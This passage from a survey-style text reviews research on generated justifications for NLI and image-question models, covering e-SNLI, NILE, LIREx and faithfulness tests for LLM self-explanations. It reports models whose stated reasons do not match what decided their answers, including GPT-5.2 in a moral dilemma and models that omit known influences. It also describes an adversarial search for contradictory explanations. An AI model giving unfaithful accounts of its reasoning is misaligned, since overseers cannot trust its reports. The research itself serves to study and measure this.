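Camburu and colleagues conclude that, for this kind of network, using such clues to produce a correct justification is about ten times as hard as using them to produce a correct label. The factor of ten is misleading because guessing among three labels gets about 33 out of 100 right, while guessing almost never produces a correct sentence. A more informative comparison is with the predict-then-explain network, which also sees the premise. On the same 100 pairs, it got 80 labels right and earned about 27.7 points for its justifications.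 That is about a fifth more correct labels than the network without the premise, and four times as many points for justifications. The networks also differed in decoder size and training, so these ratios are rough.

A correct justification is therefore much better evidence that a network has processed the premise than a correct label is. But it is evidence about the justification, and doesn't establish that the label also depended on the premise.

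### Right evidence and wrong conclusions

Attention can help a decoder find the relevant words without helping it draw the right conclusion from them. In one premise, three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street facing the camera. The hypothesis is "Three hood wearing people pose for a picture", and the correct label is entailment. The three networks responded as follows:

| Network | Label | Content of the justification | Score |
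|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | Neutral | Being in the middle of a street doesn't mean posing for a picture | 0 |
| Explain first, without attention | Entailment | Three young men are people | 0.33 |
| Explain first, with attention | Neutral | Standing in a street facing the camera doesn't mean posing for a picture | 0 |

Only the attention network mentioned the camera, the best evidence that the men are posing, but it treated this evidence as insufficient and gave the wrong label. The network without attention gave the right label and received partial credit for giving the easiest of the three necessary arguments.

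The attention network's conclusion isn't absurd, since people can face a camera without posing for it. In her thesis, Camburu calls its argument subtle and gives another reason for the score of 0, that the justification puts the men "in camouflage" instead of in hoods. The decoder produced the wrong word even though it had access to the vector for *hoods*.

A justification can also get full marks without showing that the network used the premise. For the pair about the firefighters, the attention network wrote that they "may not be putting out a fire inside of the subway station". This is correct, but it only restates the hypothesis and says that it may be false. A network that had already predicted "neutral" could write it without using the premise.

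Camburu and colleagues don't regard attention as a substitute for written justifications. They note that soft attention often fails to single out words that people can interpret. They also note that attention, like a list of highlighted words, can't show the direction of a relation such as "a woman is a person", which a sentence shows through word order.

A written explanation states the direction of an inference, so readers can see when that direction is wrong. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, gave the attention network a premise about a man and the hypothesis "A prisoner talks to two guards". It predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation "A man is a prisoner." A heat map over *man* and *prisoner* would have hidden the mistake because it doesn't show the direction of the inference.

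### Other datasets and later models

The 2018 networks' justifications didn't transfer well to other datasets. Camburu and colleagues tested predict-then-explain, without further training, on SICK-E, an NLI dataset with fairly simple sentences, and on the more varied MultiNLI. In samples of 100 pairs, the model gave correct justifications for only 30.64% of the pairs it labelled correctly in SICK-E and 1.92% in MultiNLI. Training on justifications improved label accuracy on these datasets by less than 0.3 points.

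Learning to justify labels slightly improved the sentence vectors. When Camburu and colleagues used the vectors for ten other language tasks, those from the predict-then-explain network did significantly better than those from the labels-only network on four tasks and worse on one. Vectors from a network that learned to reproduce the two sentences, instead of justifying a label, did better on two tasks and worse on six. The benefit therefore seems to come from the content of the justifications and not just from generating text.

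Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text soon wrote much better justifications. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) rebuilt the explain-first design, using GPT-2 to write justifications and RoBERTa to predict labels. On the first 100 test pairs of SNLI, the system got 77 labels right, and five annotators accepted an average of 71.2 of its justifications. Dividing 71.2 by 77 gives 92.47%, which Kumar and Talukdar list beside the 64.27% from 2018. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because different people graded the justifications and the new graders gave no partial credit. The five annotators unanimously accepted only 59 of the 100 justifications.

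Kumar and Talukdar also tested a system that chooses a label first, then presents a justification written for it. The system got 90 labels right, and its justifications scored 81.4 points, or 90.44%. With these stronger models, the order made little difference to the quality of the text. This suggests that the 2018 predict-then-explain network scored low more because of how Camburu and colleagues trained and selected it than because it put the label first.

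In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer with 11 billion parameters to write the label and then the justification as one text. It labelled 92.3% of the e-SNLI test pairs correctly. Most raters agreed that its justification supported the label for 90 of 100 pairs, compared with 78 of 100 for justifications written by people. When they also trained it on MultiNLI labels, without any justifications for that dataset, raters accepted 82% of the justifications it wrote for MultiNLI pairs.

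Narang and colleagues don't take their e-SNLI result as proof that the model explains better than people. The same model's justifications were not significantly better than the human ones in ratings collected by Schuff and colleagues. These later results also don't show how much attention contributed, because Transformers rely on attention to pass information between words and so have no matching version without it to compare against, unlike the LSTM decoder.

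Newer language models can write fluent justifications, but they are less selective than people about which labels to defend. In *EVADE* (2025), language models wrote justifications for the labels that could apply to an NLI pair, and they tended to defend all or nearly all of them, while human annotators defended far fewer. The method therefore includes a separate step to check which justifications are valid.

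## Whether a generated justification reports the evidence behind the label

A generated justification can be judged on correctness, grounding and faithfulness. It is correct if it gives a true and adequate reason for the label. It is grounded if its content comes from the sentences the network received, and not just from phrases common in the training data. It is faithful if it reports what decided the label. The graders of the 2018 e-SNLI networks assessed only correctness.

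"A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" is a correct reason for the label "contradiction" no matter how a network chose that label. The justification is also grounded if the network would have mentioned running instead for a premise about a running dog. But a network could choose the label from the word *sleeping* alone and still take *swims* from the premise to complete the sentence. Its justification would then be correct and grounded but unfaithful.

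Attention in the decoder mainly affects grounding, because it gives the decoder access to *swims* when the word is needed, though the decoder may make little use of that access. In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) trained a network that answers questions about photos and attends to the photo again while writing a justification. For new photos, 29.7% of its justifications were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.7% on a second dataset, about human activities. The difference may be because each activity photo had three human justifications, while each training question had only one. These figures don't show how many justifications were ungrounded, since a copied sentence can suit a new photo, but they show that an attention map can accompany a copied sentence.

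### What the explain-first design guarantees

Kumar and Talukdar argue that an explain-first network does not guarantee faithfulness, even though its classifier receives only the justification. The generator learns to justify the correct label, so it has to determine the label before or while it writes. The classifier then only has to recognize the label from the form of the justification, so the generator makes the decision and the text passes it on.

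In the dog example, the label is practically fixed once the decoder has written "A dog cannot". Explaining the label therefore means explaining why the decoder wrote *cannot* instead of *can* or *may*. The attention weights for that word are the only built-in evidence, and they have the same limits as a heat map over a classifier's input. The weights for *swims* are easier to interpret, since they show where the decoder probably found the word, but the decoder writes it after the label is settled.

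Kumar and Talukdar built NILE so that researchers could test the link between a justification and its label. The system has three generators, one for each label, and each writes a justification for its own label whether or not that label is right. For the dog pair, the entailment generator would have to write a justification for the claim that a swimming dog is asleep. Another model, the processor, scores each justification based on the premise, the hypothesis and the justification itself. The system outputs the label whose justification scores highest.

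The processor can reach high accuracy without judging what a candidate says. It can infer from the form which label the candidate argues for, then work out from the two sentences whether that label is right. Kumar and Talukdar therefore trained a second version on mismatched examples as well, in which the candidate has the right form but belongs to another sentence pair. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on the SNLI validation set:

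| Input to the processor | Trained without mismatched examples | Trained with mismatched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and their own justifications | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| Sentences without justifications | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Sentences with justifications of the same form from other pairs | 88.1 | 35.3 |

Removing the justifications reduces both versions to guessing, because the three labels then receive identical scores. This test alone can't show whether a version relies on the content of the justifications or only on their form. When the justifications were swapped for ones written about other sentences, the version without mismatched examples still labelled 88.1% of pairs correctly, so it relied on little more than their form.

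The other version depends on the justification's content, but perhaps not on its logic. A justification from another pair usually mentions different people and objects, and the processor could reject it for that reason alone. A harder test would give the processor a false statement about the people or objects in the original pair. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other biases could remain after their fix.

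The design reduced accuracy only slightly. NILE labelled 90.7% of test pairs correctly, compared with 91.5% for a label-first system made from the same parts. Annotators accepted about as many justifications from NILE as from the label-first system.

### Selecting evidence before writing

NILE ties the label to the text but doesn't choose which parts of the input the text should discuss. Other systems choose those parts before writing the text. In *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the photo network divides each photo into a 14 × 14 grid. One component attends to the grid and answers the question. A second component takes the photo, the question and the answer, computes a new attention map, and passes the weighted average of the grid cells to an LSTM, which writes the justification. The decoder for e-SNLI computes new weights for every word,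 but this network uses one map for the whole text. It learns where to attend from the answers and the written justifications, not from the regions that people marked.

To measure what the map contributes, Park and colleagues removed it and asked people to compare the generated justifications with human ones. Three judges assessed each of 1,000 examples per dataset. The table gives the percentage of justifications that at least two judges considered as good as the human one or better:

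| Explaining component | Questions about photos | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 40.1 | 21.4 |
| With attention | 45.1 | 38.2 |

Attention clearly helps for activities, but its benefit for questions is less certain. In the 2016 version, which had fewer questions and 250 judged examples, the results for questions were about the same without attention (34.4%) as with it (33.6%). A question may already indicate what a justification should mention, leaving less for the attention map to add.

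The attention map used to generate the justification also matched the regions people marked more closely than the map used to choose the answer. For questions, its rank correlation with those regions was 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the answer's map, and for activities it was 0.39, compared with 0.01. The justification's map is therefore more plausible, but the network computes it after choosing the answer, so it can't have influenced that answer.

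In 2016, Park and colleagues themselves distinguished introspective explanations, which reflect how a network decided, from justifications, which discuss the evidence for an answer as a person would. For questions, the rank correlation between the network's maps for answering and for justifying the answer was 0.46, so it often attended to partly different evidence in the two tasks.

One of their examples shows how easily a reader could confuse the two. Asked "Should we stop?", the network wrongly answered "no" and wrote, "Because the light is green." The network may have mistaken a red light for a green one. But the explaining component had received the answer "no", and a green light is the usual reason not to stop, so it might have written the same sentence whatever the answering component had detected.

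Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the network had answered correctly, which it had in half of the cases. People saw the correct answer but not the network's. For questions, they guessed right 57.5% of the time without an explanation, 61.5% with text from the network without attention, and 70.0% with text and a map from the full network. For activities, the figures were 51.5%, 76.5% and 80.5%. The explanations helped, but a justification often reveals the answer it was written for. Someone who knows that the right answer is "yes" and reads that the light is green can tell that the network said "no". The explanations could therefore have helped people guess without being faithful.

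For NLI, *LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) selects words instead of image regions. A RoBERTa model receives the sentence pair and one of the three labels, uses attention to relate each hypothesis word to the premise, and marks the hypothesis words that would support that label. GPT-2 then writes a justification from the pair, with the marked words in brackets. GPT-2 doesn't receive the label, which makes it less likely to produce a false statement to support one. The system repeats this for each label, producing three justifications.

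The marked words control what GPT-2 writes about. In one example, the premise describes families waiting in line for a ride at an amusement park, and the hypothesis is "People are waiting to see a movie". When only *people* was marked, GPT-2 wrote "Families implies more than one person", and when only *see* was marked, it wrote "To ride and to see are different". Zhao and Vydiswaran marked each of the hypothesis's seven words in turn and judged five of the justifications valid. Seeing the text change with the selection is much better evidence of grounding than a heat map.

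The label depends much less on the selection. An ordinary NLI classifier, which hasn't read any of the justifications, predicts the label and keeps the justification written for it. A final model then reads the sentence pair and that justification. By this point the classifier has in effect already proposed an answer, and the justification follows from it. The table shows the final model's accuracy on the SNLI test set:

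| Input to the final model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sentence pair and selected justification | 91.87 |
| Sentence pair only | 91.07 |
| Selected justification only | 62.21 |
| Separate model trained without justifications | 91.55 |

The justifications raise accuracy by 0.32 points over the model trained without them. When Zhao and Vydiswaran gave the final model one of the three justifications at random, accuracy fell only from 91.80% to 91.55%. They take this as a sign that the model is robust to poor justifications. It also means the label barely depends on which justification the model is given.

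They also ran their system with justifications from NILE's generators. With the best candidate selected, it scored 91.46%, compared with 91.80% with its own justifications. This comparison is their closest measure of how much selecting words contributes to the labels, although their generator also differs from NILE's in not receiving the label.

Annotators found that 97 of 100 LIREx justifications covered the marked words, compared with 84 of 100 for NILE. But the comparison favours LIREx, because Zhao and Vydiswaran checked its justifications against its own marks and NILE's against human ones. LIREx's marks match the human highlights with an F1 of only 61.9%, so a justification can cover all of LIREx's marks and still miss words that a human highlighted.

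### Justifications that contradict each other

If a network's justifications report stable reasons, they shouldn't contradict one another. Camburu and colleagues (2019) searched for contradictions in the output of the e-SNLI attention network. They first trained a second network to generate a hypothesis from a premise and a justification. They then turned each of the original network's justifications into its opposite, either by deleting *not* or by changing its template. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". The second network generated a hypothesis that might lead the original network to produce the opposite statement, and the researchers gave that hypothesis to the original network with the unchanged premise.

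One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. The network predicted "entailment" for the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow" and generated the justification "Snowboarding is done outside." It predicted "contradiction" for "The guy is outside" and generated "Snowboarding is not done outside." The decoder may well have attended to *snowboarding* both times, in which case the two heat maps would look much alike.

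The search started from the 9,824 test pairs of SNLI and found 1,044 contradictions, of which 540 were distinct. In a sample of 100, 82 of the proposed hypotheses were realistic, which implies about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.5% of the test pairs. The search counted only exact matches with the prepared opposites, so it must have missed others. But Camburu and colleagues found none in three attempts by hand, so an ordinary user might rarely notice one.

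A contradiction doesn't prove that either justification is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a network that detects a dog in a photo when asked about animals but misses it when asked about huskies. Its justifications could report both results faithfully, and the fault would lie in how it recognizes dogs. Similarly, the e-SNLI network may have treated snowboarding as an outdoor activity when classifying one hypothesis but not the other. The test shows that something is wrong with either the decisions or the text, but not which.

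### Words that change the label but not the justification

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) test faithfulness more directly in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They insert a word into the input and check whether the label changes. If it does, they expect the new justification to mention the inserted word.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model predicted "neutral". When the hypothesis was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model predicted "contradiction", with the justification "A man is not a tall person." The label probably changed for a good reason, that the suit is black, but the justification leaves out the color and gives a false reason.

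Atanasova and colleagues trained T5 transformers in four designs. For each input, they tried random adjectives and adverbs as well as insertions from an editor that they had trained to change the label. The table gives the results for e-SNLI in percent:

| Design | Pairs where an insertion changed the label | Share of these with an unmentioned insertion | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, text not based on the label | 65.0 | 53.3 | 34.6 |
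| One model, text based on the label | 63.8 | 48.6 | 31.1 |
| Separate models, text first | 61.2 | 58.3 | 35.6 |
| Separate models, one text for each label | 67.3 | 55.0 | 37.0 |

Generating the justification before the label did not make the justifications more faithful in this test. The label model in that design also takes the original sentences as input, so an inserted word can affect the label without passing through the justification. In the 2018 explain-first network, an inserted word could affect the label only through the justification, but the justification could still have omitted the word that made the generator switch from one form to another.

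The last column isn't an estimate of how many justifications are unfaithful. Trying more insertions would probably raise its figures, and the test doesn't assess the justification for the original input. An inserted word might also change the label indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare and that a justification should mention the insertion anyway. They checked 800 justifications by hand for paraphrases of the insertion that an automatic search might have missed, and found none.

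Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether a model's labels are consistent with its stated reasons. Most e-SNLI justifications follow templates, so the reasons can often be turned into a new premise and hypothesis. For one pair, a model answered "neutral" and gave the reason that people talking "does not mean they are having a chat". Given "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, the same model answered "entailment". They could build new inputs for 39% to 45% of the pairs, and the label changed for 8% to 10% of all pairs. Such a change is hard to reconcile with the stated reason, though the shortened sentences also lack the original context.

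### Self-explanations of language models

Current language models can justify an answer on request, which researchers call a self-explanation. The inserted-word test also works for these explanations. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) applies it with 20 insertions per example, suggested by another language model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that random insertions produce unnatural inputs. They propose measuring whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with similar, realistic inputs.

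They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They predicted it once with the original answer alone and once with the explanation as well. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

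normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Among datasets, it was highest for one on diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for one on moral dilemmas, at 6%. For the models with detailed results, 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models.

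In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men. Its first explanation was grounded in the scenario and gave a respectable reason, but the principle can't have determined both choices.

A sensible explanation might help with prediction no matter which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. For the other families, the differences were between 1.7 and 3.0 points, and all were statistically reliable. Models seem to convey something about their own decisions that another model can't. But around nine-tenths of the gain remained when another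 model wrote the explanation, so most of it doesn't require access to the model's own reasoning.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations at all. One of its points is that asking for an explanation can change how well a model answers. The test may then alter the decision the explanation is supposed to describe.

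### Training models to name what influenced them

Two groups have tried to make self-explanations more faithful by training on the model's own behaviour. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blanked out each word of an input in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They then trained two sizes of the model Tulu-2 to name the word with the largest effect. They counted an explanation as faithful if blanking out the named word changed the answer. On SNLI, the share of faithful explanations rose from 19.9% to 45.7% for the smaller model and from 17.7% to 29.9% for the larger one.

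Low scores are partly unavoidable, because a single word often doesn't decide an answer. On a dataset of sentiment in tweets, even blanking out the words in the training targets changed the answer only 30% to 34% of the time, and the trained models' scores were within about five points of that.

The training that raised the SNLI scores also lowered accuracy, from 76.0% to 68.5% for the smaller model and from 81.4% to 65.3% for the larger one. If the models became less certain of their labels, they might change them more readily when any word is removed, which would raise the score without improving the explanations. Doi and colleagues did find some transfer between tasks, as training on the tweets raised the larger model's SNLI score by 7 points.

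Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turn the inserted-word test into a reward. They reward the model for mentioning an inserted word that changed its answer, or for leaving out one that didn't. The earlier test counts only insertions that change the answer, so a model could pass it by mentioning every unusual word. Cheah and colleagues measure the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, which is zero for a model that mentions every inserted word.

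They trained the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 on e-SNLI and a dataset of questions about social situations. The correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the model mentions it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a dataset not used in training. If half of all insertions change the answer and the model mentions half of all insertions, a correlation of 0.66 means that mention and influence match for 83% of insertions.

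For comparison, Cheah and colleagues used ordinary supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but still failed to mention the influential words when they explained their decisions. A model can therefore have usable information about what affected its decision and still leave it out of its justification.

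The reward covers only the inserted word, and the models' learning was fairly specific to the kind of insertion. Training on random words transferred slightly to phrases that state a user's opinion for Llama but not for Qwen. The title of *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises a more general problem. Tests that change the input and compare outputs can show whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, but not how the model produced them.

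### Linking generated sentences to their sources with attention

Current systems also use attention to find the passage that supports a generated sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this with scores fitted to predict the effect of deleting a passage. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) describes a method for long documents with both text and images. Given a question and an answer, the method averages the attention from selected heads in a single run of the model and cites the passages or images that score above a threshold.

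The researchers selected the heads using 90 examples with known evidence. They replaced that evidence with material from another document and kept the heads whose attention to those positions dropped most. On 608 other examples, the method located the evidence better than the same model did when prompted for citations, and was about seven times faster.

The researchers call this selection causal. It does show that the evidence causes the heads to attend to it, but not that those heads affect an answer. The answers in the test also come from the dataset rather than from the model being examined. Readers can use the method to find where to check a claim, but a correct citation of this kind isn't evidence that a model used the passage.

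*FACTUM* (2026) uses attention to detect citations that a model has invented. One of its scores averages the vectors of the source documents by attention weight and compares the direction of this average with that of the vector at the citation. A high score requires the content the model attended to to resemble what it carries forward into the citation, so heavy attention to the sources isn't enough by itself.
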